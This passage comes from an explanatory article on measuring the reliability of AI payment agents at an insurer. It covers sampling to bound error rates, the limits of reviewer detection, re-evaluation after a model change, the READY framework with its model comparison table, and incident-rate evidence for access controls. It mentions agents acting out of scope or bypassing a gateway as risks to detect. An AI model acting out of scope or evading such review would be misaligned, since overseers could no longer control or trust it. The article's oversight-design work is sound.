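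If the sample contains one error, the team would need about 4,700 samples in total to support the same claim. But one error is only weak evidence that the agent misses the target. An agent that makes one wrong payment in 2,000 beats the target comfortably, yet it would still show at least one error in 3,000 samples about 78% of the time.

The limit of 0.1% after 3,000 clean samples holds only if reviewers recognise every wrong payment. It rises to 0.125% if they recognise 80% of them, and to 0.5%, or ten wrong payments a day, if they recognise 20%. Duplicates are especially hard to recognise because each payment looks correct on its own.

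The team should draw the sample from the payment system's records, because a payment that bypassed the gateway will not be in the gateway's log. It should also spread the sample over time. The insurer makes 3,000 payments in a day and a half, but payments from a single stormy weekend provide little evidence about the rest of the year.

### Why a changed model restarts the count

Suppose the team has collected 2,900 clean samples when the supplier replaces the model, and the new model gets 1% of payments wrong. There is a 37% chance that the next 100 samples will also be clean. The team would then report an error rate below 1 in 1,000 when the actual rate was ten times higher, because 2,900 of its 3,000 samples came from the old model.

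An agent needs a new evaluation when its prompt or tools change. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) require one after any material change to the agent, its tools, its environment or the kind of cases it handles. A company that only raises its reliability target can recalculate from existing results.

At 20 reviews a day, the insurer would need 150 days to reach 3,000. If the supplier changes the model every quarter, the insurer can review only about 1,800 payments between changes, enough to support a claim that the error rate is below about 1 in 600. The insurer could instead review 100 payments a day for the first 30 days after each change, using 3 hours and 20 minutes of staff time a day, and then return to 20. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that some firms did not adapt their monitoring as their systems changed.

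### Measuring reliability and review before launch

A company with past cases and known answers can begin testing before launch. Chatrath and colleagues work mainly at Scale AI, which sells training data and testing for AI. Their framework, Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY), measures how reliable an agent and its human reviewers are together. It then looks for the cheapest way of choosing cases for review that still meets the company's target. In its simplest form:

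reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

- c is the share of cases the company accepts without review.
- a is the share of those accepted cases that the agent gets right.
- h is the share of reviewed cases that end up right.

The researchers tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits. One type of audit asked whether an intensive care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent searched the patient's record, then gave a verdict and a confidence level. The researchers used half the cases to choose a confidence level below which a person would review the verdict, then tested that level, unchanged, on the other half. To qualify at a target of 76%, a system needed a lower 95% confidence bound of at least 76%, not just an average that high.

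| System | Right without review | Cases sent to review | Reliability with review | Lower bound | Qualified at 76% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Only with every case reviewed |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but Sonnet 5's stated confidence better indicated which verdicts were wrong. If the claims agent needed review at these rates, handlers would check 592 payments a day with one system and 784 with the other. At two minutes each, the difference is 6.4 hours of work a day. A risk committee could use this figure before launch, and could not get it from accuracy scores alone.

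Comparisons at a single target are noisy. Some systems report only a few distinct confidence values, so the researchers could not always choose a cutoff that just met the target. Qwen 3.7 Plus needed review of 61.9% of cases and MiniMax M3 needed 33.9%, although the two were equally accurate and Qwen's confidence values were more informative.

The study's main weakness is that nobody reviewed the cases. The percentages in the table depend on an assumption that 90% of reviewed cases end up right. The researchers calculated the lowest share at which each system would still qualify, which was 68% for Sonnet 5 and about 81% for GPT-5.4. A second-line risk team could compare these minimums with its own reviewers' results on deliberately wrong test cases.

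The test is also too small for a payment agent. Even 375 correct results out of 375 would only show an error rate below about 0.8%. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, the insurer would need to test about 3,000 past claims, again without an error. The insurer handles that many in two days, but people would have to determine the right answer for each one. Operational risk should keep these test claims to itself. If the claims department adjusts the review rule after seeing the results, Chatrath and colleagues require a new set of cases.

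### Comparisons of incident rates

Some sources link particular controls to lower incident rates. The chief executive of Teleport, which sells software for managing access, writes in TechRadar's *AI agents are creating a major security blind spot in financial services* that organisations giving agents broad access report far higher incident rates than those enforcing least privilege. A small comparison by VentureBeat suggested that incident rates are also lower where credentials are separate rather than shared. EY found that companies with connected controls more often stopped incorrect actions before they took effect.

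These comparisons are about controls on agents, so they don't show whether companies have fewer incidents when the risk team can read the logs or test the stop switch. They also can't separate the effect of a control from the habits of the companies that adopt it, since a company that enforces least privilege is probably careful in other ways too. Better logs can raise the number of incidents a company reports.

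A company could run a fairer test while introducing one of these arrangements. If the insurer had 100 agents and could connect only half of them to a gateway this year, it could choose the first 50 at random. An independent team would then search both groups' payment and access records in the same way and count the out-of-scope actions. With groups this small, if ten agents in one group and five in the other acted out of scope, the difference could easily be due to chance, so several companies would have to pool their results.
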